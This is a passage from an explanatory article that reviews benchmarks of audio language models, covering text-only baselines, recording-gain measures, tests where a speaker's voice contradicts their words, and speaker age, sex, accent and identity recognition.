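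Those are 2025 systems, but a newer experiment gives a similar result. *AudioJev* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model that also chooses among listed options, and compared it with text models that read Whisper's transcripts. The model is unrelated to Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-Jev apart from a shared interface idea. On 3,931 of MMSU's shorter clips, it scored 61.70%, and the text model Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.77%. That 0.9-point lead is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.68 points.

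The text model is newer than the one Lv and colleagues built their system on, so the two systems differ in more than their input. Using one model for both inputs gives a fairer comparison. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 60.14% on the MMSU clips from the recordings and 56.96% from the transcripts, so the sound added about three points. On MMAU, which includes music and other sounds, it scored 68.64% and 55.22%, a gain of about 13 points from the sound.

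The transcript scores also depend heavily on which text model reads the transcript. Lv and colleagues gave the same Whisper transcripts, without the audio, to six text models, and their MMSU accuracy ranged from 37.7% to 60.8%. A developer could therefore raise an audio language model's MMSU score considerably by giving it a better language model, without improving how it processes audio.

Qwen3.5-4B got 60.74% of the full MMAU set right when given Whisper transcripts instead of audio. Two thirds of the benchmark is about music and environmental sound, for which the transcripts contain little or nothing useful. The model must have answered many of the music and sound questions from the wording of the question and the options.

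### Answering without the recording

A question-only baseline measures how much of the score comes from the words by giving the model the question and the options but no recording or transcript. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models this way in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, using MMAU's 1,000-question subset, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. One MMAU question, about the source of "the moo sound", can be answered from the text alone.

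On average, the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without the recording. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. Subtracting the chance level from the scores with and without the recording gives a better estimate of how much accuracy above chance the models keep.

| Benchmark | With recording (%) | Question only (%) | Chance (%) | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept after subtracting chance |
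|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU subset | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 72% | 42% |

Even after the correction, text alone accounts for roughly a third to a half of how far these models score above chance. The models in this average differ widely. DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1% on MMAU without the recording, which is close to chance. Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% without it and 75.0% with it.

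Part of this ability comes from audio training. Audio Flamingo 3 was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model that scores 45.5% on the same questions. Without the recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 scores 15 points higher. Foo and colleagues conclude that multimodal training improves the model's ability to guess from text. Training on thousands of questions about sounds plausibly teaches a model which answers tend to be correct, and it can use this knowledge without audio.

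The effect complicates the history of MMAU scores. Three generations of Alibaba's open models, from 2024 and 2025, show steady progress on the subset:

| Model | MMAU with recording (%) | MMAU question only (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 63.9 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.8 | 48.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (Instruct) | 77.4 | 56.6 | 20.8 |

From the first model to the last, accuracy on MMAU rose by 13.5 points with the recording and by 18.3 without it, so the difference between the two shrank by 4.8 points. This doesn't mean that hearing got worse, because a model may hear the answer to a question that it could also have guessed, and such a question adds nothing to the difference. On MMAR the difference grew from 20.3 to 25.6 points over the same three models, so better hearing probably did contribute to the MMAU gain, though the MMAU total can't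 show how much.

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and tested the pieces separately. Of the questions that a model answered correctly with the recording but not without it, only 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole recording. This is limited evidence of shallow listening, because a question counted as not needing the whole recording if any one piece led to the right answer. A model that guessed at random among four options on five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time. For paralinguistic questions, needing only one piece is also not a flaw, since a speaker's accent or gender is usually audible in any few seconds of speech.

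Among the multiple-choice questions, those about speech depended most on the recording. On MMAU, accuracy on speech questions fell from 67.2% to 39.5% without the recording, a drop of 27.7 points. On MMAU-Pro, accuracy on questions about environmental sound fell only 2.9 points, and the models did slightly better on open-ended questions without the recording.

Some researchers replace the recording with silence instead of leaving it out, and others use a recording from a different question. Foo and colleagues explain that silence is a poor substitute because earlier work found that a silent clip by itself disturbs a model's answers. In *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, Nam (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni-30B the correct recording, an empty one and a mismatched one, and sorted training questions by how the answers changed.

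None of these substitutes can measure what the voice contributes, because they remove or obscure the words too. Removing the recording of a sobbing caller takes away both the sobs and the sentence "That's everything I have until Friday." The 27.7-point drop on speech questions could therefore come entirely from missing words. Loud noise also hides consonants as well as tone. To measure the voice, researchers have to keep the words and change the rest of the audio.

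### Two ways to measure the recording gain

Peng and colleagues did this with 13,707 items from 92 tasks in AudioBench, AIR-Bench, Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2, MMAU, MMAU-Pro and MMSU. They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all the tasks.

Peng and colleagues divided the tasks into three main classes. For the 36 lexical tasks, a transcript is usually enough. The 30 global-attribute tasks ask about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's age, the emotion or the number of people talking. The 12 within-recording structure tasks ask where something happens or how two parts compare, such as which word the speaker stressed or which of two segments is higher in pitch. They left the other 14 tasks, which mix words and sound, out of the class averages.

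A task's category depends on what determines its correct answers, and its name can be misleading. Dynamic-SUPERB has a stress-detection task that seems to belong with structure, but its correct answers are the dictionary stress of single words, which anyone who knows English can work out from the spelling. Gemini got 92.5% of a 40-item sample right from the transcript alone, so Peng and colleagues dropped the task.

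They put every remaining item to each model five times, with the same question and options but different evidence:

| Label | Evidence besides the question and options |
|---|---|
| $N$ | nothing |
| $A$ | Whisper's transcript of the recording |
| $T$ | a synthetic voice reading that transcript |
| $O$ | the original recording |
| $AO$ | the transcript and the original recording |

Each letter also stands for the accuracy under that condition. For the caller with forty dollars, $A$ is the written sentences, $T$ is a computer voice reading them evenly, and $O$ is the sobbing call. The recording gain then has two versions:

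$$S = O - T \qquad\qquad H = AO - A$$

$S$ is how much more accurate a model is on the original recording than on a synthetic reading of the same words. $H$ is how much more accurate a model with the transcript becomes when it also gets the recording.

For $T$, the software reads each transcript once in a female voice and once in a male voice, and Peng and colleagues average the two results because a single synthetic voice could supply the right answer by accident. If the question asks for the speaker's gender and the real speaker is a woman, a model that recognizes the voices correctly will answer "female" to the first reading and "male" to the second, scoring 50%, no better than guessing. The readings were accurate, with a word error rate of 1.4% against the transcripts.

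### Gemini against the open models

On lexical tasks, Gemini scored 90.2% and the open models averaged 76.9%. The recording gains for all these models were between −0.3 and +1.2 points. Gemini gained no more from the sound than the open models did, so its 13.3-point lead reflects a better language model.

The other two classes look very different. The table gives accuracy with the original recording and both gains. The $T$ column is $O - S$.

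| | $O$ (%) | $T$ (%) | $S$ (points) | $H$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global-attribute tasks** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 47.6 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Mean of 19 open models | 46.7 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Difference | 28.6 | 10.7 | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| **Within-recording structure tasks** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 49.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Mean of 19 open models | 33.5 | 30.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
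| Difference | 41.9 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 19.9 |

Gemini leads by 28.6 points on attribute tasks. When both sides get a synthetic voice instead of the real speaker, it still leads by 10.7 points, which must come from better use of the words, the options or the general sound of speech. The other 17.9 points, or 63%, are the difference in recording gain. On structure tasks, Gemini leads by 41.9 points, of which 18.6 remain with the synthetic voice and 23.3, or 56%, are the difference in recording gain.

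$H$ gives slightly lower shares, 55% and 47%. These are approximate, because $H$ measures the step from $A$ to $AO$ and so isn't strictly a component of the lead in $O$. Peng and colleagues conclude, with that caveat, that about half or more of the open models' deficit lies in the recording gain.

The difference between Gemini and the open models looks larger still as a share of the questions each missed with synthetic voices. Gemini missed 52.4% of the attribute questions, and real recordings raise its score by 27.7 points, a little over half of what it missed. The open models missed 63.1% on average and gain 9.8 points, about a sixth. On structure tasks, such as hearing which word a speaker stresses, Gemini again gains about half of what it missed, and the open models gain less than a twentieth.

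Individual models differ from the averages. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest open model in the study, scored 59.9% on attribute tasks ($S$ = 18.4 points) and 49.8% on structure tasks ($S$ = 12.0 points). Gemma-4 12B, the model without a separate audio encoder, scored 78.3% on lexical tasks, a little above the open-model average. On attribute tasks it scored 34.7% with an $S$ of −0.4, so it did no better with the real speaker than with the synthetic one, but its $H$ was +5.2. Both measures are worth reporting because they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

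### Objections to the measurement

A model might understand synthetic voices less well than natural ones for reasons unrelated to the cue being tested, which would lower $T$ and inflate $S$. If so, models should score clearly higher on the original recordings in the lexical tasks, which ask about content, but they don't.

The check doesn't cover tone, though. A synthetic reading of the debt call sounds calm, so a model that detects tone well may answer "neutral" when it might have guessed "sad" from the written words alone. If the real caller was sad, $T$ is then lower than the score possible from the words alone, and $S$ is too large. If the real caller was calm, the synthetic voice produces the right answer by accident, and $S$ is too small. These errors need not cancel out.

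$H$ avoids the problem because it involves no synthetic speech, but a model given a transcript may rely on the text and use the recording less than it otherwise would. That would make $H$ too small, and $H$ is indeed lower than $S$ in every class average for attribute and structure tasks. Since neither problem affects the other measure, the pattern that appears in both is fairly secure, though the exact number of points is less certain.

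$T$ and $A$ come from the same Whisper transcript, so a word that Whisper omits is missing from both references. This matters for disfluency detection, one of the structure tasks, because Whisper tends to leave out fillers such as "um". A model that merely recognises "um" in the recording would earn a recording gain, even though a fuller transcript would have given it the same answer. The low word error rate of the synthetic readings doesn't rule this out, because it compares them with the transcript and not with what the speaker said. So for a few tasks, the gain may come partly from ordinary transcription. On lexical tasks, the near-zero gains suggest that Whisper missed little of importance.

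Including only one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also limits the comparison. Gemini did well on these short recordings, where most items are one question about one clip, but on the long recordings of *MuLA-Bench* it got only 26.6% of the acoustic questions right, well behind Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. *MuLA-Bench* also scores missing responses as zero and requires models to locate events in time, so the low score doesn't mean that Gemini can't hear tone. A lead in recording gain on short clips may not carry over to an hour-long meeting or a live phone call, where a model has to notice a cue before anyone asks about it.

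## Tests in which the voice contradicts the words

The recording gain measures how much accuracy the sound adds, but not whether a model follows the words or the voice when they disagree. Conflict items test this. In one, a man's voice says, "Being female, I feel empowered to contribute to society in meaningful ways," and the model is asked whether the speaker is male or female. A cascade would answer "female", so a model that keeps answering "male" on items like this must be using the sound.

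When a question has four options, one fits the voice, one fits the words, and two fit neither. Random guessing would match the voice 25% of the time and the words equally often. A model that used only the words would never match the voice. In these tests, unlike ordinary ones, a score below chance usually means that the model answered from the words, though malformed answers can also lower the score.

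A model may follow the words because it can't hear the vocal cue, or because it hears the cue but gives the words more weight. Conflict items can't separate these explanations without further controls.

### Neutral sentences, sarcasm and wordless sounds

LISTEN, the emotion test by Chen and colleagues, has 7,939 questions in four conditions. In the first three, models receive the written words, the recording or both. They choose among five to ten emotions. The table gives the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a majority baseline for the questions that include a recording.

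| Condition | Questions | Majority baseline (%) | Text only (%) | Audio only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 3,428 | 16.9 | 96.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| Words and voice agree | 3,155 | 26.5 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and voice conflict | 381 | 39.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Sounds without words | 975 | 32.6 | – | 15.7 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 96.6% to 34.9% in the first row doesn't show that it reads well and hears badly, because the two scores measure different things. When the model has only the written sentences, the correct answer is always "neutral", so 96.6% is how often it said "neutral", and its prediction-marginal baseline is also 96.6%. With the recordings, the correct answer varies, and 34.9% is 22 points above the baseline of 12.8%. People also often miss the intended emotion in CREMA-D, one source of these recordings. The model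 therefore hears a good deal of the emotion in these voices.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 34.0% from the recordings alone and 19.8% when it also got a transcript of the neutral sentences, even though the transcript contained only words that were already audible. Three of the other four models also scored slightly lower with the transcript, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved.

The conflict items are sarcastic lines from television shows. Their source corpus gives one emotion label for the words and another for the delivery. From audio alone, the five models scored between 35.8% and 38.5%, just below the majority baseline. The test has so few questions that each score has a margin of error of at least five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose happiness, neutral, surprise or sadness when given only the text, but often chose ridicule or frustration when given the recording. It apparently detected the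 sarcasm but couldn't identify which emotion the sarcasm expressed.

On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, all five models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the majority baseline but above their prediction-marginal baselines of 9.3% to 12.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "neutral" for most emotions. Because there were no words for the models to follow, these results are better evidence of poor hearing than anything in the conflict condition.

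The answer key is flawed for the condition in which words and voice agree. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) points out that LISTEN uses each clip's original emotion label even for the text-only question, although in corpora such as IEMOCAP that label describes the delivery. If an actor says a bland sentence angrily, a model that only reads the sentence is marked wrong unless it answers "anger". The text-only scores of 31% to 39% therefore understate how well models recognise emotion in words. The first condition avoids this problem because its sentences were neutral by design.

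### Speakers who misdescribe themselves

Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, introduced VoxParadox, a test made entirely of contradictions. It has 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each of ten tasks. GPT-4o wrote sentences that claim a false attribute and never mention the true one. The researchers then produced the speech in ways that fix the true answer:

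| Task | How the researchers fixed the true answer |
|---|---|
| Age, gender | a synthetic voice whose catalogue entry gives the speaker's age and gender |
| Pitch, loudness, speed, vocal range | software made a lower and a higher version of one clip, and the three versions play in random order |
| Intonation | markup that sets the rise and fall of the synthetic voice |
| Number of speakers, speaker identity | clips in different synthetic voices, joined in a known order |
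| Emotion | an expressive synthetic voice, with a separate emotion classifier to reject unclear clips |

Whisper had to transcribe every clip without an error. The emotion classifier received its clips backwards, so that it couldn't use the words.

Pang and colleagues report two scores. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the true label, the one in the voice. Adversarial-label agreement (ALA) is the share that match the false label, the one in the words:

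$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\text{true}}\right] \qquad \text{ALA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\text{adv}}\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The gender questions have two options and the others have four, so random guessing would score 27.5% on both measures. The twelve models averaged 15.3% accuracy and 64.3% agreement with the false label.

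| Model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with false label (%) | MMSU paralinguistic subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 17.5 | 69.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.6 | 80.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6 | 81.6 | 36.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 51.1% on MMSU's paralinguistic questions to 24.7% on VoxParadox. The contradiction may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests contain different tasks and all the voices in VoxParadox are synthetic. The agreement scores are stronger evidence that the words mislead models. GPT-4o Audio chose the one false answer that matched the words on more than four fifths of the questions, and poor hearing or random guessing alone would not produce that rate.

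Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92.5% of the speaker-counting questions right but averaged 17.2% on the other nine tasks. Audio Flamingo 2, the most accurate model, got 99.0% on gender but averaged 23.3% on the rest, about what guessing would give. Pang and colleagues suggest that Audio Flamingo 2 relies less on the words because its encoder learned to match sounds with written descriptions rather than to transcribe speech. The encoder may well help on gender, but the model may be guessing on most of the other tasks.

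The false answer is also less clear in the four tasks that compare pitch, loudness, speed or range. In the published example, the voice says three times that it is speaking at a high pitch, but the options are orders such as "low-high-medium". No option matches this claim, so agreement with the false label is harder to interpret in these tasks than in the gender or age task.

To find out whether the words caused the errors, Pang and colleagues played the clips backwards to seven of the models. Reversed speech is unintelligible but keeps its pitch, loudness and voice quality. Where the order of events mattered, they reversed the answers too. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 43.9%, and its agreement with the false label fell from 81.6% to 25.9%, close to the guessing rate. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 38.8%. These models can detect some of the cues that they don't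 use when the words are intelligible, but not very well, since 43.9% is only about 16 points above guessing. Reversal may also spoil some cues, so their true accuracy could be higher.

### When the question names the voice

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on emotion, background sound and speaker identity, using 2,756 mostly synthetic clips. The questions refer to the sound directly, for example "What is the emotional tone of the speaker's voice?" The models answer in their own words, and a language model classifies each answer as matching the sound, the misleading text, or neither.

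The test has three levels. At level 1, the spoken words contradict the voice or the background. At level 2, the words match the sound, but a written prompt makes a false claim about it, such as "The speaker sounds very sad and melancholic in this recording" when the voice is happy. Level 3 combines contradictory words with a false prompt. The table shows the share of answers that matched the sound.

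| | Emotion, level 1 (%) | Background, level 1 (%) | Speaker, level 1 (%) | Speaker, level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 51.7 | 75.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 4.3 | 37.9 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 4.3 | 54.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 14.3 | 71.1 | 32.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 66.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 | 2.9 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
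| SALMONN | 9.8 | 5.3 | 72.8 | 27.6 |

The speaker questions give the clearest result. Human listeners identified every speaker's age and gender correctly, and three open models were right about 70% of the time at level 1. Adding a false written prompt cut the models' scores by more than half. On emotion, the listeners were right only about half the time, so some clips are probably unconvincing. But every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. Only the listeners were given options to choose from.

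Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than its predecessor on emotion and speaker identity. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow instructions more closely may also follow misleading text more closely. This can explain only part of the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash already scored lower at level 1, where there is no misleading prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, appears to be the newest frontier model with published results on LISTEN, VoxParadox, DEAF or ALME (described below), and newer models may behave differently.

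GPT-4o Audio's scores near zero could have come from refusals. To check this for emotion, Xiong and colleagues gave it the conflict clips with a prompt that stated the correct emotion, and it answered correctly 93.6% of the time. With a false prompt at level 2, it gave the false answer 94.8% of the time. The model therefore did answer emotion questions, and its answers usually followed the prompt, whether it was true or false. The check doesn't cover speaker identity, where GPT-4o Audio is known to refuse questions, so refusals may explain its 0.9% score there.

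Xiong and colleagues also conclude that the models perceive the sound but don't act on it. They base this on a sensitivity score, the share of items on which the grade changes when a matching voice replaces a contradictory one. A cascade would get a perfect score. If the sentence is happy, a cascade answers "happy" to both recordings, and the grader marks that correct for the happy voice and wrong for the sad one, so the grade changes although the answer doesn't. GPT-4o Audio could therefore have reached its 94.0% sensitivity on emotion without hearing any emotion in the voice. The reversed-audio test is much better evidence that models hear cues they don't use.

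### Writing against speech

Part of the preference for text is unrelated to tone. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) paired recordings with accurate, misleading or irrelevant written descriptions in 3,000 samples, and found that six models favoured the text over the audio. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tested contradictions between the spoken and written words alone. The test, ALME, has 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item combines a volunteer's recording with a transcript in which one detail is wrong, such as "five cats" in place of "three cats". The model must choose between the two versions, and the prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be incorrect and an instruction to answer from the audio.

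Billa's measure is the text dominance ratio, the share of valid answers that follow the transcript:

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{followed text}}{\text{followed text} + \text{followed audio}}$$

Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, GPT-4o Audio 23.2%, the open model Ultravox 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio 63.2%. Billa then replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript and kept the same warning, so Gemini and GPT-4o had to choose between two written versions. Gemini followed the false one 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. Gemini could understand the speech, since it answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, but it relied less on the same information when it arrived as sound than as text.

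The same formula gives 90% for GPT-4o Audio's VoxParadox scores. The model usually follows spoken words over a false transcript when the prompt tells it to, but it rarely follows a voice over the words in the same recording. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different prompts.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how often Gemini follows a false transcript. On the English and Japanese items, it did so 19.0% of the time with the standard warning and 3.8% of the time when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. The rate was 7.9% with a command to ignore the transcript completely, and it rose to 33% when the model had to transcribe the speech before answering. Such large shifts with the same model and recordings mean that a good part of text dominance comes from how the model weighs its sources.

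### Whether following the words means not hearing the voice

In ordinary conversation, what people say about themselves is good evidence. If a caller with a deep voice says she is a woman, a polite listener believes her. If an old voice says "I am a child", a reasonable listener might instead suspect a joke, a quotation or a poor recording. VoxParadox's questions, such as "What is the most likely age group of the speaker in the audio?", don't specify whether the speaker's own statement counts as evidence, so a model that answers "child" may be reading the question differently from the researchers.

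DEAF's more explicit questions partly answer this objection. On emotion, they name the voice, and the models still follow the words. On speaker identity, however, the same models do far better than on VoxParadox:

| Model | VoxParadox, age (%) | VoxParadox, gender (%) | DEAF, speaker, level 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 17.5 | 4.5 | 71.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0 | 14.5 | 54.7 |
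| Qwen2-Audio | 2.0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |

DEAF's questions are about "perceived" gender and how old the speaker "sounds", which encourages a model to judge the voice. The tests also differ in voices, scripts and answer formats, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in scores. Still, Qwen3-Omni's 4.5% on gender in VoxParadox can't mean it is unable to tell a man's voice from a woman's.

In VoxParadox's human control, sixty people judged each of 200 sampled items. They answered 80.9% correctly when told to judge the voice and 88.7% when told to judge the words, so the cues are audible, although less so for age (61.1%), emotion (60.9%) and intonation (56.2%). But the listeners were told which evidence to use, while the models got only the question, so the control doesn't show how people would interpret the questions. A fairer comparison would give people the same question without the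 instruction and count how many follow the words.

The most direct control is to test whether the model can hear the cue when nothing contradicts it. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* before studying conflicts. They built 3,594 items on emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm, and found that models followed the text 78% of the time on average when a written claim contradicted the recording. They excluded a model from a category if it scored below chance from the audio alone. Baichuan-Omni-1.5, for example, got 9.9% on emotion, against a chance level of 12.5%, so its errors there are weak evidence of how it weighs words against voice. Most of the models passed. The researchers also found that blocking the influence of the false claim inside Qwen2-Audio cut text-following from 100% to 38% in free answers but left it at 98% in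 multiple-choice answers, so the answer format can hide a change in how a model handles the conflict.

*One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) applied a similar control to background sounds and spoken claims about them. Step-Audio-2-mini put sounds in the right order 72.6% of the time when nobody spoke, 96.8% when a speaker described the order correctly and 7.5% when the speaker described it wrongly. The recordings weren't identical across the three conditions, but differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the 65-point drop between no speech and a wrong description. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also found that the audio evidence can still be recovered from inside models whose answers follow the text.

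Synthetic speech is another possible explanation. *HumDial-EIBench* (2026) used human recordings and compared clips whose emotion contradicts the words with clips whose emotion agrees with them. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy fell from 68% on the matching clips to 46% on the contradictory ones in English, and from 70% to 34% in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao fell from 64% to 40% in English and from 74% to 54% in Chinese. The words therefore mislead models even when the voices are real, but the effect looks smaller than in DEAF, where GPT-4o Audio got 0.4% of the emotion conflicts right. The emotion items are also the closest of these tests to what a phone agent would meet, because many people say they are fine while crying, but few misstate their own pitch as VoxParadox's speakers do.

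## Recognising who is speaking

Ordinary recordings, in which the words don't contradict the voice, give a fairer picture of how well models recognise a speaker. Peng and colleagues report accuracy on individual speaker tasks for two open models:

| Task | Chance (%) | Gemma-4 12B (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's sex (IEMOCAP) | 50 | 52.4 | 96.5 |
| Is there more than one speaker? (VCTK) | 50 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
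| Number of turns in a dialogue (MMSU) | about 25 | 40.4 | 50.5 |
| Speaker demographics (MMAU-Pro) | about 25 | 48.1 | 62.7 |
| Speaker identification (MMAU-Pro) | about 25 | 75.0 | 100.0 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B almost always recognised the speaker's sex, which most benchmarks call gender, while Gemma-4 12B did little better than chance. Gemma's higher scores further down the table don't contradict this, because the words of a dialogue often reveal where the speaker changes. An answer usually follows a question, for example, and Peng and colleagues class both MMAU-Pro tasks as mixtures of words and sound. The identification scores would also fit a test of only eight questions, so the perfect score means little.

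### Sex, age and accent

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on more than 22,000 real recordings, mostly from public lectures. A program extracted facts about each speaker from official biographies and public records, and marked each fact as stated or inferred. The researchers discarded the inferred facts and checked the others by hand. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer matched the label.

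| Model | Sex (%) | Age (%) | Accent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of nine models listed as open-source | 92.9 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 94.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.7 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 16.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 38.6 | 54.1 |

Most of these models recognise sex reliably, but only one got at least half the ages right. The columns aren't directly comparable, because sex has two possible answers and the other traits have more.

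Age is hard for specialised systems too. *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition* (Hechmi, Trong and colleagues, 2021) used ages from celebrity databases to train several systems to estimate age from speech. The best was wrong by 9.4 years on average. Test builders therefore group ages into broad bands. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, groups the ages recorded in existing corpora into three bands: teens (10–19), adults (20–59) and seniors (60–100). A betting company needs to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, but both fall in the teenage band, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could do the age check.

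Broad age bands also tend to be unbalanced, so Liao and colleagues use macro-F1, which weights every band equally. If 80% of the speakers are adults, a model that always answers "adult" would get an F1 of 89% for adults and 0% for the other two bands, giving a macro-F1 of about 30%.

Accent labels have a similar problem when researchers infer them from a speaker's country. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the accents that models mentioned while comparing celebrity voices from VoxCeleb1. They counted an accent as correct if it matched the speaker's nationality. "Scottish accent" was correct for a British speaker, but "Hispanic accent" was wrong for a Mexican speaker, although it may describe the voice well.

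Gemini 3 Flash was right in 85.0% of the cases where it named an accent, and GPT-4o Audio in 82.7%. Because 63.9% of the speakers are American, a model that always answered "American" would score about 64% without listening. Both models beat this baseline by around 20 points, a much smaller margin than they have over picking one of the 36 nationalities at random, which would be right about 3% of the time.

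### Guessing a trait from the topic

A speaker who mentions grandchildren or a school exam reveals something about their age. In *SPARC* (2026), systems had to judge from transcripts alone whether the speakers shared a trait, such as age group.

Such comparisons are usually measured by equal error rate. A system rates how likely each pair is to match, and pairs above a threshold count as matches. Raising the threshold causes more missed matches and fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, so 0% is perfect and 50% is guessing. On age group, the best system in *SPARC* had an equal error rate of 44.7% when the topics differed and 44.0% when they were the same. Text models that turn a transcript into a vector were at chance on accent when the topics differed. So in ordinary talk, a transcript of a few hundred words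 contains little information about age, and a high age score is unlikely to come from the topic alone.

HearSay also tested models on transcripts instead of audio. On most traits, even the best transcript score was well below random guessing, and the paper concluded that the models had used the voice when they were given audio. The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that can't hear the speaker may reasonably reply that it can't tell. That reply counts as wrong, whereas a guess would sometimes be right.

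The same benchmark's results on other traits are more doubtful. Qwen3-Omni-Flash got 61.2% of the speakers' income groups right, against 24.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. These scores may reflect a lecture's subject and vocabulary, which are plausible clues to income, or a model's habit of giving one answer. To detect such habits, HearSay also asked the questions with empty recordings and counted how often each answer came up.

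### Are these two clips the same person?

Recognising an individual requires much finer distinctions between voices than recognising a speaker's sex, which rules out only about half of all other people. *AHELM* plays a model two clips from VoxCeleb2, another celebrity collection, and tells it to "take your best guess" on whether the speakers are the same person, answering yes or no. The label is reliable because the corpus records who is speaking in each clip.

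Thebaud and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, from which they calculated equal error rates. They used three lists of pairs from VoxCeleb1. The hard list contains no pairs of a man and a woman.

| System | Original list (%) | Extended list (%) | Hard list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated speaker-recognition system | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 22.62 | 21.88 | 38.91 |
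| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.01 | 34.83 | 45.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15 | 37.09 | 47.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13 | 45.64 | 44.26 |

A useful comparison is an imaginary listener who recognises sex perfectly and nothing else. With random pairs, about half of the different-speaker pairs have the same sex. Suppose the listener rejects every mixed pair and accepts a share $x$ of the same-sex pairs at random. It then misses $1-x$ of the true matches and wrongly accepts $x/2$ of the others. The two errors are equal when

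$$1-x=\frac{x}{2}, \qquad x=\frac{2}{3}$$

which gives an equal error rate of 33%. On the hard list, where sex is no help, the listener would be at 50%.

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did slightly worse than this listener on the first two lists and slightly better on the third, which suggests that they judged identity mostly by sex. GPT-4o Audio must have used something more, such as accent or tone quality, but on the original list its error was still about 25 times the dedicated system's.

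Gemini 3 Flash did worse than the imaginary listener on the first two lists, even though it named the speaker's sex correctly 92.2% of the time in the same replies. It evidently made poor use of its own descriptions when it gave its confidence. The scoring method may explain part of the error, because no model used more than 16 of the 101 possible confidence values, which creates many ties. But ties can't plausibly explain an error rate near 45% when sex alone would give 33%.

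### When a model declines to answer

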